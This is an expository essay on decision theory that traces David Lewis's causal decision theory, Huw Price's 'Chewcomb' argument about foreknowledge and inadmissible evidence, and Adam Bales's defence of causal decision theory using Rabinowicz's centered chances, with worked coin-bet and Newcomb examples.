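# Adam Bales's "The Pauper's Problem" and causal decision theory

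## Causal decision theory and the case David Lewis set aside, 1969 to 1982

In "The Pauper's Problem" (*Philosophical Studies*, 2016), Adam Bales asks what an agent should do when they know in advance how a chance process, such as a coin toss, will turn out. Bales concludes that some versions of causal decision theory handle such cases properly, and that the cases favor Wlodek Rabinowicz's version.

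Decision theory is the study of rational choice. Most decision theorists hold that a rational agent picks the available act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. They disagree about which probabilities to use. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act with the best expected effects. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act that would be the best news to learn you had done. The two usually agree, since an act is usually good news because it has good effects.

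David Lewis, a philosopher at Princeton, published an influential account of how beliefs should reflect chances in 1980 and one of the founding papers of causal decision theory (CDT) in 1981. Foreknowledge is hard to handle because it involves both his account of chance and his decision theory.

### Newcomb's problem

The case that divides the two theories first appeared in a 1969 paper by Robert Nozick. Huw Price (2011) describes it roughly as follows in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*. You have an opaque box and a transparent box that holds $1,000 in front of you. You may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the prediction was that you would take only that box, and nothing if the prediction was that you would take both. The predictor is right about 99% of the time.

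| | Opaque box empty | Opaque box full |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Nozick presented this as a clash between two principles that both seem safe. Under the dominance principle, you should prefer one act to another if it leaves you at least as well off in every state of the world and better off in some, provided your choice does not affect which state obtains. Taking both boxes is $1,000 better in each column of the table, and the money is already in place or absent. Under the other principle, you should maximize expected utility, and on the natural way of calculating it, taking one box has a much higher expected utility. Later writers mostly treat the problem as a dispute between two ways of calculating expected utility.

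The evidential way goes back to Richard Jeffrey's work of 1965. Credence is an agent's degree of belief, measured from 0 to 1. Write C(O | A) for the agent's credence that outcome O comes about, given that the agent does A, and V(O) for the value of that outcome, which here is just the money. Then:

V(A) = Σ C(O | A) × V(O)

The evidential value of taking one box is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0, or $990,000. For taking both boxes it is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. With these payoffs, taking one box has the higher evidential value whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

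The causal way replaces C(O | A) with a probability that reflects only what the agent can bring about:

U(A) = Σ P<sub>causal</sub>(O | A) × V(O)

This probability differs between acts only if the acts causally affect the outcome. Your choice doesn't affect what is in the opaque box, so the probability that the box is empty is α for both acts. Taking one box is then worth (1 − α) × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth α × $1,000 + (1 − α) × $1,001,000, which simplifies to $1,000 + (1 − α) × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more for every value of α, so a causal decision theorist can choose without having any opinion on whether the million is there.

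Lewis favored taking both boxes. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), he says that the two sides rely on different kinds of conditional. One-boxers use an indicative, that if they take one box they will be millionaires, while two-boxers use a counterfactual, that if they took only one box they would be a thousand poorer than if they took both. One-boxers, who go home with millions, taunt two-boxers with the question in the title. Lewis replied that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because the predictor had reserved it for people who would choose irrationally.

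Lewis did not think this reply should move a one-boxer. Suppose the predictor announces that the million will instead go to whoever makes the choice that is irrational by EDT's standard. This policy is impossible, because once the agent believes that a certain choice will bring the million, that choice becomes the better news and is therefore rational by EDT's standard. So a one-boxer can consistently deny that a rational agent could ever expect to lose out to irrational ones in this way. Lewis called the result a standoff.

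### Credence, chance and inadmissible evidence

Chance is the objective probability of an event at a time, such as one half for heads on a fair coin. Unlike credence, it does not depend on what a particular agent believes. In "A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance" (1980), Lewis connected the two with a rule he called the Principal Principle, which requires credence to match known chance unless the agent has inadmissible evidence. His rough statement of it in *Philosophical Papers Volume II* is that anyone who is certain a coin is fair must give equal credence to heads and tails. He thought this link was what distinguished chance, and that a feature of the world that did not constrain rational belief in this way should not be called chance.

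Most evidence about a coin bears on the next toss only through the coin's chances. If you learn that the coin is bent, or that it landed heads in 70 of its last 100 tosses, you may revise your view of the chance of heads, and your credence in heads changes with it. Inadmissible evidence bears on the outcome of a chance process in some other way. Ordinary people have no such evidence. Lewis had in mind possibilities such as time travelers, seers and circular spacetimes, through which information about the future could reach the past. The philosopher Ned Hall later called all such sources "crystal balls" and pointed out, in a passage that Price quotes, that the question arises even if none exist, as long as an agent has good grounds for thinking that one does.

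Lewis's own example, from a 1994 paper, is a fair coin that will land heads in 99 of the next 100 tosses. The description is consistent, because a fair coin has a minute chance (about 8 in 10<sup>29</sup>) of producing such a run. Lewis said it would be an "obvious blunder" to read the Principal Principle as requiring a credence of one half in heads from someone who knows both that the coin is fair and that 99 of the tosses will land heads. If the agent doesn't know which toss will land tails, the sensible credence in heads on the next toss is 0.99. The chance of heads is still one half, but the agent's information about the run is a better guide to the outcome than the chance is.

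Lewis also held that credence guides action. On his view, to have certain credences is more or less to be disposed to act in the ways they make reasonable. So it seems that a person whose credence in heads is 0.99 ought to bet accordingly.

### Lewis's formula

Stalnaker gave the first formula for CDT in his *Letter to David Lewis* (1972), nearly a decade before Lewis's paper. He suggested calculating expected utility with the probabilities of conditionals instead of conditional probabilities. To evaluate an act A, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by the probability that it would follow if he did A, then adds up the results. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed a theory of this kind in 1978.

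The formula works as long as there is always a fact about which outcome each act would have. Lewis denied that there always is, and J. Dmitri Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* gives an example of the problem this creates. Someone offers you, at a price of $100, a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. You would be certain to lose either $99 or $100. But suppose it is indeterminate how the coin would land if you took the bet. Then neither "if you took the bet, you would lose $99" nor "if you took the bet, you would lose $100" is true. Both get probability zero, so every term in the sum is zero and the formula gives the absurd result that the bet is worth $0, no worse than declining it.

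Lewis's 1981 paper, "Causal Decision Theory", avoids this by putting the agent's uncertainty somewhere else. A dependency hypothesis, written K, is a full specification of how what the agent cares about depends on what the agent does. The agent spreads credence over these hypotheses, works out how good each act would be if a given hypothesis were true, and takes the average:

U(A) = Σ<sub>K</sub> C(K) × V(A & K)

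Newcomb's problem needs only two hypotheses, that the opaque box is empty and that it is full, and the sum again favors taking both boxes by $1,000. Lewis insisted that the weights be the unconditional credences C(K) and not C(K | A), the credences given that the agent does A. Weighting by C(K | A) would turn the formula back into V(A), the evidential value. He wrote that any difference between the two sets of weights is the "news-bearing aspect of the options that we meant to suppress".

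When outcomes are chancy, a dependency hypothesis lists what the chances would be if the agent did each act, rather than what would happen. Suppose a ticket costs $60 and pays $100 if a coin lands heads, and you think it equally likely that the coin is fair and that it has a 0.8 chance of heads. Buying the ticket doesn't affect the coin, so there are two hypotheses, each with credence one half. If the coin is fair, buying is worth 0.5 × $40 − 0.5 × $60, or −$10. If it is biased, buying is worth 0.8 × $40 − 0.2 × $60, or $20. The average is $5, against $0 for declining, so you should buy. Lewis adopted this account despite misgivings about whether even the chances would always be determinate in this way.

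In Lewis's formula, V(A & K) is itself an evidential quantity. It averages the values of the ways things could go, weighted by the agent's credence in each, given A and K. The calculation for the ticket used chances in place of those credences. The Principal Principle permits this because an agent who knows the chances and has no inadmissible evidence will have credences that match them.

### An agent with foreknowledge

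Someone has foreknowledge when a future event causes their knowledge of it, as when a reliable oracle or crystal ball reports the event. Newcomb's predictor does not need foreknowledge, since a good enough psychologist could make the same predictions from facts about your past. An oracle who reports how a coin will land supplies inadmissible evidence, so the swap in the last paragraph is no longer allowed.

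You are offered the same $60 ticket, you know the coin is fair, and an oracle tells you that it will land heads in 99 of the next 100 tosses. The only dependency hypothesis left is that the chance of heads would be one half whether or not you bought the ticket. Your credence in it is 1, so the value of buying is V(A & K). That value is −$10 if you weight the two results by their chances, but $39 (0.99 × $40 − 0.01 × $60) if you weight them by your credences.

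CDT's verdict depends on the version of the theory. Lewis's formula, read literally, uses the agent's credences and gives $39. Jordan Howard Sobel and James Joyce instead build the weights from the probability that each outcome would have if the agent acted, and if one takes that probability to be the chance, the answer is −$10. Gallow proves that these versions agree with Lewis's under a list of assumptions, including that the agent has no inadmissible evidence about the future. Without that assumption, they disagree about whether to buy the ticket.

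Buying looks right, and a causal decision theorist can so far agree, because the oracle's report holds whether or not you buy. The case is harder when the foreknowledge is tied to the act. An oracle might tell you only how the coin will almost certainly land if you buy. The coin is still fair and buying still does not affect it, but your credence in heads given that you buy now differs from your credence in heads given that you decline. If you use those credences to calculate V(A & K), the result depends on what an act indicates about things it does not affect, which Lewis chose his weights to prevent. If you use the chances instead, you ignore good evidence about the coin, which Lewis had called a blunder. Price built his argument against CDT on this conflict.

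Lewis knew that such cases were difficult. They come up in his 1981 paper, where he compares his theory with an unpublished one of Sobel's. The two theories are equivalent given an assumption about which Sobel had reservations. Lewis replied that these reservations concerned only the "extraordinary case" of an agent who thinks he may have foreknowledge of the outcomes of chance processes. Lewis said he knew of no reason to doubt the assumption in any other case. Adopting it therefore meant setting aside a few very special cases, on which he had "no firm views". He added in parentheses that he thought them "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems", even though Newcomb's problem was the main reason for having a causal theory.

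The abstract of Bales's paper places this last phrase in a letter from Lewis to Rabinowicz, but it comes from page 18 of Lewis's published paper, as Price cites it. Rabinowicz published a comparison of the two theories, *Two Causal Decision Theories* (1982), and exchanged letters with Lewis that year. Price printed some of the letters as an appendix to *The Lion, the 'Which?' and the Wardrobe* (2009). In a passage Price quotes, Lewis said it seemed to him "completely unclear what conduct would be rational" for an agent with foreknowledge of this kind. He then went further than he had in print, suggesting, only as a "maybe", that the distinction between rational and irrational conduct presupposes something that is missing in the abnormal case. If so, there is no correct choice that CDT fails to recommend, and EDT has no advantage in these cases either.

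## Huw Price's argument against causal decision theory, 2012

In 2009, Price first circulated his argument that Lewis's view of inadmissible evidence conflicts with CDT, under the subtitle "Reading Lewis as a Closet One-boxer". The full version appeared in the *Philosophical Review* in 2012 and starts from a simple betting game.

### The Chewcomb game

In Huw Price's chancy Newcomb problem, which he calls "Chewcomb" for short, God offers you a free bet on a fair coin. A correct bet on heads pays $100, a correct bet on tails pays $50, and a wrong bet costs nothing. Satan, who has a crystal ball, then tells you that although the coin is fair, it will land tails about 99% of the time when you bet on it and about half the time when you don't. You know that both are telling the truth, and you expect to play many times.

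| | Value using the chances | Value using Satan's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bet heads | 0.5 × $100 = $50 | 0.01 × $100 = $1 |
| Bet tails | 0.5 × $50 = $25 | 0.99 × $50 = $49.50 |

The evidence favors tails even though the chances favor heads. A fair coin can have such a run, as in Lewis's own example. Price notes that this one is odd only because you know of it in advance.

The game has two versions. In the forced game you have to bet on one side or the other, so your credence in tails is 0.99. In the optional game you may also decline and receive nothing, so Satan's information gives you only conditional credences in tails, 0.99 if you bet and 0.5 if you decline. The extra option matters for CDT because Lewis's formula uses unconditional credences, even though the option looks irrelevant because nobody has a reason to turn down a free bet.

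Price first works with two simple hypotheses, that the coin lands heads and that it lands tails. In the forced game, Lewis can give tails a weight of 0.99 and bet on it. In the optional game, the 0.99 is conditional on an act, and Price says the only unconditional probability left is one half, which favors heads.

That step is open to doubt. If your credence that you will bet is p, your unconditional credence in tails should be 0.99p + 0.5(1 − p). Tails is the better bet once this exceeds two thirds, which happens when p is above about 0.34. Most people's credence that they will accept free money would be far higher, so CDT would favor tails in both games. To avoid this result, Price has to claim that you have no credence about what you will do while you are still deciding. He defends that claim later in the paper, but Rabinowicz rejects it.

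### The dilemma for Lewis

Price puts the two games together to form a three-way dilemma.

| Forced game | Optional game | Problem for Lewis |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | Conflicts with his view of inadmissible evidence |
| Tails | Heads | Treats the two games differently for no good reason |
| Tails | Tails | Conflicts with CDT |

Betting heads in both games means ignoring Satan, which Lewis would have to count as a blunder.

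Betting tails in the forced game and heads in the optional game seems to satisfy both of Lewis's views, but strangely, adding the option to decline reverses your preference between the two bets even though you would never decline. The philosopher Arif Ahmed pointed out to Price that this violates Independence, the principle that a new option should not change how you rank the old ones. Your bet would also depend on whether you first agreed to play and then picked a side, or made both choices at once.

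Betting tails in both games looks sensible, but Price argues that it conflicts with CDT. As with the $60 ticket, Lewis's formula favors heads if V(A & K) is calculated from the chances and tails if it is calculated from your full evidence. In the optional game, that evidence includes what your decision to bet indicates about the coin, and Lewis meant to suppress information of that kind.

This seems to be the weakest part of the dilemma. Your credence in tails is 0.99 whichever side you bet on, so Satan's information distinguishes betting from declining but not one bet from the other. Someone who bets tails does so because they have noticed how the coin tends to land when they bet, not to get good news about it. A causal decision theorist could arguably accept this without giving up the reasons for preferring CDT.

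Price also denies that Lewis can set the games aside as special cases. Lewis's view of inadmissible evidence already settles the forced game, Price argues, and it would be odd for the optional game to have a different answer. Newcomb's problem is also an extraordinary case, so Price asks why we should trust CDT there if it offers no guidance in others.

### A coin toss in place of the predictor

Price's two-box version, "Boxy Chewcomb", is much closer to Newcomb's problem. God offers you the contents of an opaque box, which you will collect tomorrow. The box will contain $1,000,000 if a fair coin lands tails at midnight and nothing if it lands heads. You may also take a transparent box containing $1,000. Satan whispers that the coin lands tails in 99% of future cases in which people take one box, and heads in 99% of those in which they take both.

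The payoffs and conditional credences match those in Newcomb's problem, so EDT again favors taking one box. CDT again favors taking both, because your choice doesn't seem to affect a fair coin. This version avoids the weakness in the betting game, because the two acts now indicate different things about the coin. A causal decision theorist who follows Satan's evidence here would be choosing an act for the news it brings.

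Causal decision theorists have a standard reply, which Price takes from James Joyce. Suppose you take one box and find the million. The coin landed tails, and would have done so even if you had taken both boxes. You would then have had $1,001,000, so taking one box cost you $1,000. This complaint doesn't apply to someone who bets tails in the simpler game and wins $50, because they would have won nothing by betting heads.

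A causal decision theorist might therefore bet tails in both of the simpler games and still take two boxes in this one. Price concedes that this position could be defended, but says that someone would need to formulate CDT so that it gives both results. (Bales replied in 2016 that some versions of CDT can handle foreknowledge.) Price himself denies that the coin would have landed tails anyway.

### Hall's view of chance and Price's view of causation

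Lewis and Ned Hall agree about what you should believe when a crystal ball reports that a coin will land tails, but they disagree about the chance. Lewis leaves it at one half and makes an exception to the Principal Principle. Hall treats chance as an expert whose opinions you should adopt. In *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004), he distinguishes experts who know a lot from experts who are good at judging how evidence bears on a question, and he compares chance to the second kind. On this view, your credence should match the chance conditional on everything you know. The chance of tails given a reliable report of tails is high, so no evidence is inadmissible.

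Price points out that moving to conditional chances does not achieve this by itself. Someone could insist that a fair coin has a one-half chance of landing tails even given Satan's report. Hall's view rules this out because, by his definition, chance can't disagree with a reasonable assessment of all the evidence.

Price suggests defining causation in the same way, so that B causally depends on A if and only if an expert deciding whether to bring about A would take P(B | A) to differ from P(B). He calls this view "EviCausalism". It nearly follows from Hall's view if we also assume that causing something means raising its chance. Given Satan's report, the chance of tails is higher if you take one box than if you take both. You can choose to take one box, so you can raise the chance of tails.

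Price says the same about Newcomb's problem. On his account, the contents of the opaque box causally depend on your choice, even though the predictor has already filled it. CDT then recommends taking only the opaque box, as EDT does. Joyce's reply no longer works against a one-boxer who accepts this, because they will say that taking both boxes would have gotten them only $1,000.

Price doesn't insist on using the word "cause" in this way. You could keep the ordinary notion of causation and treat Newcomb's problem as an exception to CDT, much as Lewis treated crystal balls as an exception to the Principal Principle. Either way, Price thinks taking one box is the rational choice. But he rejects keeping the ordinary notion while insisting that CDT has no exceptions. He compares this position to that of a "mad-dog objectivist" who bets heads in Chewcomb whatever Satan says. He isn't sure anyone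 holds this view of chance, but he thinks two-boxers hold its counterpart for causation.

Price asks two-boxers to show that causation, as they understand it, should constrain rational choice, a demand like the one Lewis made of theories of chance. They could answer that a credence is supposed to fit what will happen, and so should use all the evidence, while a choice is supposed to make things go better, which already seems to be a causal matter. Price would say that this answer assumes the notion of causation he is questioning.

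### The smoking gene

Suppose smoking is harmless, but a gene makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Smoking is then a sign of cancer, and critics say EDT wrongly implies that people who enjoy smoking should give it up. Price's account of causation seems to make matters worse, because it appears to imply that not smoking can cause people to lack the gene. Price agrees that saying so would "add idiocy to irrationality".

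Price answers that smoking is not evidence of the gene for the person who is deciding. He draws on an older argument, the tickle defense. If the gene influences a rational choice, it does so through the agent's desires and beliefs, perhaps as an urge to smoke. Once the agent notices the urge, the choice gives them no further evidence about the gene. Lewis accepted this for fully rational agents, but objected that decision theory should also guide people who lack such self-knowledge. Price, following Paul Horwich, replies that such people have mistaken beliefs, and that an act can still be correct relative to mistaken beliefs.

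Price also proposes a test that both sides can use, in which a random device is imagined to assign people to acts. People assigned to smoke would have the gene as often as people assigned not to, so Price sees no reason to abstain. If Newcomb's predictor can see the future, people assigned to take one box would still find the million, and Price would take one box. But a predictor who relied on psychology would do badly at predicting random assignments, so Price would take both boxes in that case. He therefore disagrees with ordinary CDT in fewer cases than it first appears.

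The test is useful only if your own choices are like random ones from your point of view, and Price argues that they are. If you could know about an earlier state correlated with your choice, you could choose in a way that breaks the correlation. This argument doesn't cover a state you could never discover in advance. Price says that any correlation with such a state that remains after deliberation is causal by his definition, which will not persuade anyone who doubts the definition. He also admits that his account ties the status of causation to that of free will, because it requires agents to see their acts as uncaused while they deliberate.

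### The 2018 restatement

Price later made a similar argument with Yang Liu in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists* (Price and Liu 2018), without starting from Lewis's views about chance. They use a 1954 example from the philosopher Michael Dummett. You discover that an envelope never contains a bill if you say "Click!" before opening it, and months of investigation turn up no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational to keep saying "Click!", even though the letters had already been posted. Price and Liu add a charge of tuppence for each "Click!", which turns the example into a Newcomb problem. You save tuppence by staying silent, whatever the envelope contains, but you never get a bill when you pay.

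Dummett called the relation between the word and the letter "quasi-causation" in 1954, because he thought a cause could not come after its effect. By 1964 he was willing to speak of backward causation. Price and Liu argue that causal decision theorists have trouble with either description. If they define causation by something other than rational choice, such as a rule that causes never come after their effects, they need to explain why a person who wants fewer bills should care about that rule. If they define it as whatever makes one act a rational means to an end, they can't use causal facts to decide whether it is rational to say "Click!", because they would have to settle what is rational first.

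Price and Liu's evidentialist asks causal decision theorists, "Why won'cha get rich?" In the smoking case they have a good answer, because people who give up smoking to avoid cancer will get it just as often. The evidentialist accepts this and smokes. In Newcomb's problem, both sides expect one-boxers to end up richer, but the evidentialist disputes that they would have done even better by taking both boxes. This version of the argument has the advantage of applying to causal decision theorists who disagree with Lewis about crystal balls. But it relies heavily on the idea that a rational policy is one that pays well in the long run, which two-boxers have never accepted.

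### Absurd but not irrational

Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024) reject that idea in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, published in *Philosophies*. They argue that missing out on riches can make an agent look absurd without making the agent irrational. They compare such an agent to someone who ignores a friend's superstition, walks under a ladder, and immediately trips and loses their keys. The person looks ridiculous but made no mistake. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxers can look ridiculous in this way because they usually go home without the million, and one-boxers can too because they give up $1,000.

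Bourne and Caddick Bourne don't think Price's account of causation changes this. A one-boxer can now deny that taking both boxes would have made them richer, but two-boxers could always deny that taking one box would have made them richer. A two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty will say that taking only that box would have left them with nothing. The two sides judge each other by standards they don't share.

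They advise a causal decision theorist who takes Price's dilemma seriously to become a mad-dog objectivist and bet heads in Chewcomb as well. They admit this is uncomfortable, partly because giving up a chance of $100 is a less vivid mistake than walking away from $1,000. They also accept that someone might bet tails because they can't bear to look so absurd, without changing their view of what is rational.

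This way out of the dilemma is consistent, but Lewis could not take it without giving up his view of inadmissible evidence. It is also harder to defend than taking two boxes. One-boxers and two-boxers can agree about how likely each of them is to find the million, and a two-boxer gets an extra $1,000 whatever is in the opaque box. By contrast, someone who bets heads in Chewcomb must either expect heads half the time, despite evidence they consider reliable, or expect tails and bet on heads anyway.

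## Bales's 2016 answer and the version of causal decision theory it favors

Price aimed his dilemma at Lewis's formula, but causal decision theorists have several ways of working out what an act would bring about, and Bales relies on this variety to defend CDT. In the abstract of "The Pauper's Problem", Bales claims that foreknowledge is not fatal to CDT, and that foreknowledge favors the version proposed by Wlodek Rabinowicz, a philosopher at Lund University.

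Bales can show that foreknowledge isn't fatal to CDT with a single version that handles it well, but to favor Rabinowicz's version he also needs cases that the other versions handle worse. The abstract describes the problem only in general terms, but a simple coin bet is enough to show how the versions differ.

### Lewis, Sobel and Rabinowicz on what an act would bring about

Gallow, in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, recommends Bales's paper for its overview of how Lewis, Sobel and Rabinowicz differ, and he puts their theories into a common form. A world, in this setting, is a complete way things might be, including what you do and how every coin lands. You don't know which world is actual, so you spread your credence over the possibilities. The expected utility of an act is the average of what it would be worth in each of them:

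U(A) = Σ<sub>w</sub> C(w) × U<sub>w</sub>(A)

To find U<sub>w</sub>(A), the worth of the act in world w, you list the outcomes it might have and weight the value of each by how likely the act would be to bring it about there:

U<sub>w</sub>(A) = Σ<sub>O</sub> P<sub>w</sub>(O if A) × V(O)

The sum includes worlds in which you don't do A. In those worlds, U<sub>w</sub>(A) is what A would have been worth if you had done it. The versions of CDT differ in their weights, P<sub>w</sub>.

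Newcomb's problem doesn't reveal the disagreement, because the contents of the opaque box are already settled and past events no longer have chances between zero and one. By contrast, an untossed coin has a one-half chance of landing heads even in a world where it will land tails.

According to Gallow, Lewis's weights are in effect the chances at the time of choice. But as with the $60 ticket, an agent with foreknowledge has to choose between those chances and the credences that Lewis's formula strictly calls for. Using the chances means ignoring the oracle, and using the credences can turn Lewis's theory into EDT. If you are certain that a coin is fair and that your act A doesn't affect it, only one dependency hypothesis K is left, with a weight of 1. Lewis's sum is then V(A & K), which for you equals V(A), the evidential value of the act.

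Wolfgang Schwarz explains in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory* that Sobel started from a conditional linking an act A to a result B. The conditional holds if B is the case and would remain so if you did A, or if B is not the case but A would cause it. You then weight the value of each world by your credence that A would lead to it in this sense. This definition seems well suited to a coin that your act doesn't influence, because a coin that is going to land tails would presumably still land tails if you bet on it. But Sobel thought the definition needed a more general form for cases in which what would happen if you acted is a matter of chance, and coin tosses are the standard example.

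In its general form, Sobel's theory takes the weights as basic instead of deriving them from dependency hypotheses, which makes it more flexible than Lewis's. Lewis thought the two theories were equivalent for practical purposes, but Rabinowicz gave a counterexample in 1982 to show that Sobel's applies to a wider range of decisions. Listwa argued for the same conclusion in 2018 with a new counterexample, the "Faulty Signal Problem".

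Rabinowicz's own proposal is more specific about the weights, which it takes to be centered chances. Unlike ordinary chances, which depend only on what happens before the agent chooses, centered chances also depend on what actually happens afterward. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Letters from long ago*, illustrates the difference with an act that turns out badly because of an event that was very unlikely at the time. With ordinary chances, the act's utility in the actual world may still be high, because the bad result gets so little weight. With centered chances, its utility there is negative, because the unlikely event did take place and so had a centered chance of one given the act.

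This doesn't mean that the agent should have known better. Rabinowicz distinguishes the utility of an act in the actual world from its expected utility, which averages over all the worlds the agent thinks possible. With centered chances, the uncertainty about a toss lies in the agent's credences about which world is actual, rather than within the individual worlds. That seems to be the right place for it if the agent has an oracle, because an oracle's report changes those credences but not the ordinary chances.

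### Strong Centering

Part of Rabinowicz's idea can be stated exactly, as a principle Gallow calls Strong Centering. If you do A in world w, then doing A in w is certain to result in w itself. In other words, when you actually do something, the results it would have are the results it does have.

Sobel and Rabinowicz both noticed that ordinary chances violate this principle. If the weights are ordinary chances, then in a world where you bet on heads and lose, betting would have had a 50% chance of winning, even though you did bet in that world and lost.

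Lewis's position is puzzling because he rejected Strong Centering in his decision theory, yet his 1973 theory of counterfactuals includes a matching principle that if A and C are both true, then C would be true if A were. Gallow finds his motivation unclear and points out that Lewis could not have accepted Strong Centering and kept his formula. The formula requires each act to have the same likely results in every world that fits a given dependency hypothesis. Under Strong Centering, the likely results of betting on a fair coin differ between a world where you bet and win and a world where you bet and lose. That would be a reason to reject Strong Centering if there were an independent reason to prefer dependency hypotheses, but Lewis didn't offer one. He spent much of his 1981 paper arguing that the differences between his formula and its rivals hardly matter.

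### A bet you know you will lose

In an example from Gallow, you can bet $50 that a fair coin will land heads. You gain $100 if it does and lose the $50 if it lands tails. An oracle has told you that it will land tails. You are certain the oracle is right, and your betting has no influence on the coin. You should obviously decline the bet.

The table gives the value of betting in each of the four possible worlds. The middle column uses ordinary chances. The right-hand column adds Strong Centering and changes nothing else.

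| World | Ordinary chances | With Strong Centering |
|---|---|---|
| You bet, coin lands heads | $25 | $100 |
| You bet, coin lands tails | $25 | −$50 |
| You decline, coin lands heads | $25 | $25 |
| You decline, coin lands tails | $25 | $25 |

With ordinary chances, betting is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50, or $25, in every world. Declining is worth nothing, so you should bet. No oracle could change this advice, because it doesn't depend on which of the four worlds you think you are in. Price's mad-dog objectivist would accept this result, but it is hard to see why anyone else should.

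Strong Centering improves matters in the worlds where you bet. You know that the coin will land tails, so you are in one of the two tails worlds. If p is your credence that you will bet, then:

U(bet) = p × (−$50) + (1 − p) × $25 = $25 − $75p

This is negative when p is above one third and positive when p is below it. If you are 90% sure that you will bet, betting is worth −$42.50 and you should decline. If this advice makes you 90% sure that you will decline, betting is worth $17.50 and you should bet, so the advice reverses each time you become that confident of following it.

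CDT's advice also depends on what you expect to do in other decisions. Gallow thinks that in most of them the advice contains some truth, because whichever option you are about to take, you should expect the other to turn out better. But in the Pauper's Problem, someone who is about to decline knows that the coin will land tails and that betting would cost them $50. Strong Centering alone therefore gives bad advice to the people who are about to make the right choice.

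Without the oracle, the problem disappears, because your credence in heads is one half whether or not you bet. The $100 and −$50 outcomes in the worlds where you bet average $25, which is also the value of betting in the worlds where you decline, so betting is worth $25 with or without Strong Centering. This fits Rabinowicz's remark that his theory makes little practical difference except in "some rather peculiar cases". Foreknowledge is useful for comparing versions of CDT because it is one of the few things that can make them give different results.

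The trouble in this bet comes from the last row of the table. If you decline and the coin lands tails, the value of betting is still $25, as though the coin might have landed heads if you had bet. If we assume instead that it would still have landed tails, the entry becomes −$50, and betting is worth −$50 whatever you expect to do. Gallow's own solution is to require this assumption.

### How much depends on the worlds where you decline

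The same question affects the games that Price used against Lewis. In his two-box game, Satan reports that the coin toss nearly always favors people who take one box. Suppose we accept Strong Centering but otherwise use ordinary chances. People who take one box can expect $990,000, and taking both would have been worth $501,000 to them. People who take both can expect $11,000, and taking one would have been worth $500,000 to them. Taking one box is worth $489,000 more in either case, so it is the better choice no matter what you expect to do.

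This would be a surprising result for a theory meant to ignore what an act merely indicates. Under the theory, the lucky toss that goes with an act counts in the act's favor, on the assumption that the toss would not have been lucky if the agent had acted differently. If the toss would have come out the same way whatever the agent did, taking both boxes is $1,000 better, as causal decision theorists usually say.

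Strong Centering alone also does badly in Price's simpler game, where a correct bet on tails pays $50 and a correct bet on heads pays $100. Someone certain they will bet tails expects $49.50 from that bet. Since they won't bet heads, the value of betting heads is calculated from the ordinary chances and comes to $50. On this theory, they should therefore switch to heads for an expected gain of 50 cents. But if they become certain they will bet heads, that bet is worth only $1 and tails is worth $25.

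| Decision | Strong Centering alone | Toss the same whatever you do |
|---|---|---|
| $50 bet with tails foreknown | Bet only if p is below one third | Decline |
| Price's betting game | No stable choice | Bet tails, if you expect to bet |
| Price's two-box game | Take one box | Take both boxes |

Price had asked for a formulation of CDT that recommends following Satan's evidence in the betting game but still taking both boxes. A version that keeps the toss the same in every world does this, at least for people who expect to bet. It therefore supports Bales's claim that foreknowledge is not fatal to CDT, whether or not it is the version Bales had in mind.

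The answer for the betting game still assumes that you have a credence about whether you will bet, which Rabinowicz accepts and Price denies. The answer for the $50 bet doesn't need this assumption if the toss would land the same way whatever you do, because you can then decide from the oracle's report alone.

### What centered chances hold fixed

Rabinowicz's theory gives the answers in the right-hand column only if centered chances also apply in worlds where the agent doesn't perform the act. His published summary doesn't settle whether they do. In his example, the agent does perform the act, so Strong Centering is enough to explain it. But his general description is broader, since he says that centered chances depend on events after the choice, and a coin toss is such an event whether or not anyone has bet on it.

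Gallow endorses Rabinowicz's case for Strong Centering but says that none of the main causal decision theorists, including Rabinowicz, has explicitly discussed the further requirement. If so, the best answer for the $50 bet goes beyond what Rabinowicz clearly stated, though he might well have welcomed it.

Rabinowicz may have wanted more than Strong Centering. He admits that a precise definition of centered chances is "not easy to frame", although he thinks the concept can be made intuitively clear. If Strong Centering were the only change, a definition would be easy. In worlds where the agent does the act, the actual result would get a probability of one, and in all other worlds the ordinary chances would apply. A difficulty arises only if later events are also supposed to matter in worlds where the agent does something else. This is weak evidence for the broader interpretation.

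When you ask what would have happened if you had bet, you can hold fixed only the events that betting wouldn't have influenced, such as the toss. If you decline, you still have your $50 at the end of the day, but it would be absurd to conclude that you would still have had it after losing the bet. A definition of centered chance would therefore have to use the notion of causal influence, so it could not explain that notion.

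Most causal decision theorists can accept this, since their theory already relies on judgments about what an act influences. A theory also doesn't need a complete definition of influence to give clear advice about simple cases, and everyone can agree that betting $50 has no effect on an ordinary coin. Price would be harder to satisfy, since on his account of causation the toss in the two-box game depends on the agent's choice. He could accept the rule about holding fixed what the agent doesn't influence and still take one box. Centered chances can show that CDT is consistent with taking an oracle seriously, which Price had doubted, but they can't refute his account of causation.

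This also limits how far the cases support Rabinowicz over Sobel. Sobel's conditional already includes results that would still hold if the agent acted, which seems to be what the $50 bet requires. Rabinowicz also explains how to extend this idea to chancy events. That advantage over Sobel is large if centered chances cover worlds where the agent declines, but much smaller otherwise.

### Bales on "Why ain'cha rich?"

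Even people who follow a version of CDT that handles foreknowledge well leave Price's two-box game without the million. Bales's *Richness and rationality* (2018) addresses the general complaint that CDT foreseeably leaves people worse off. Some philosophers think this decisively undermines CDT. Bales sides with Lewis and Terry Horgan, who think it settles nothing, and concludes that the argument ends in deadlock and that a more recent variant by Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden does not break the deadlock.

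A deadlock is a modest result for a defender of CDT, because it gives evidentialists no reason to change their minds. But it would be enough to answer the charge, made by Price and Liu among others, that winning less proves two-boxers irrational.

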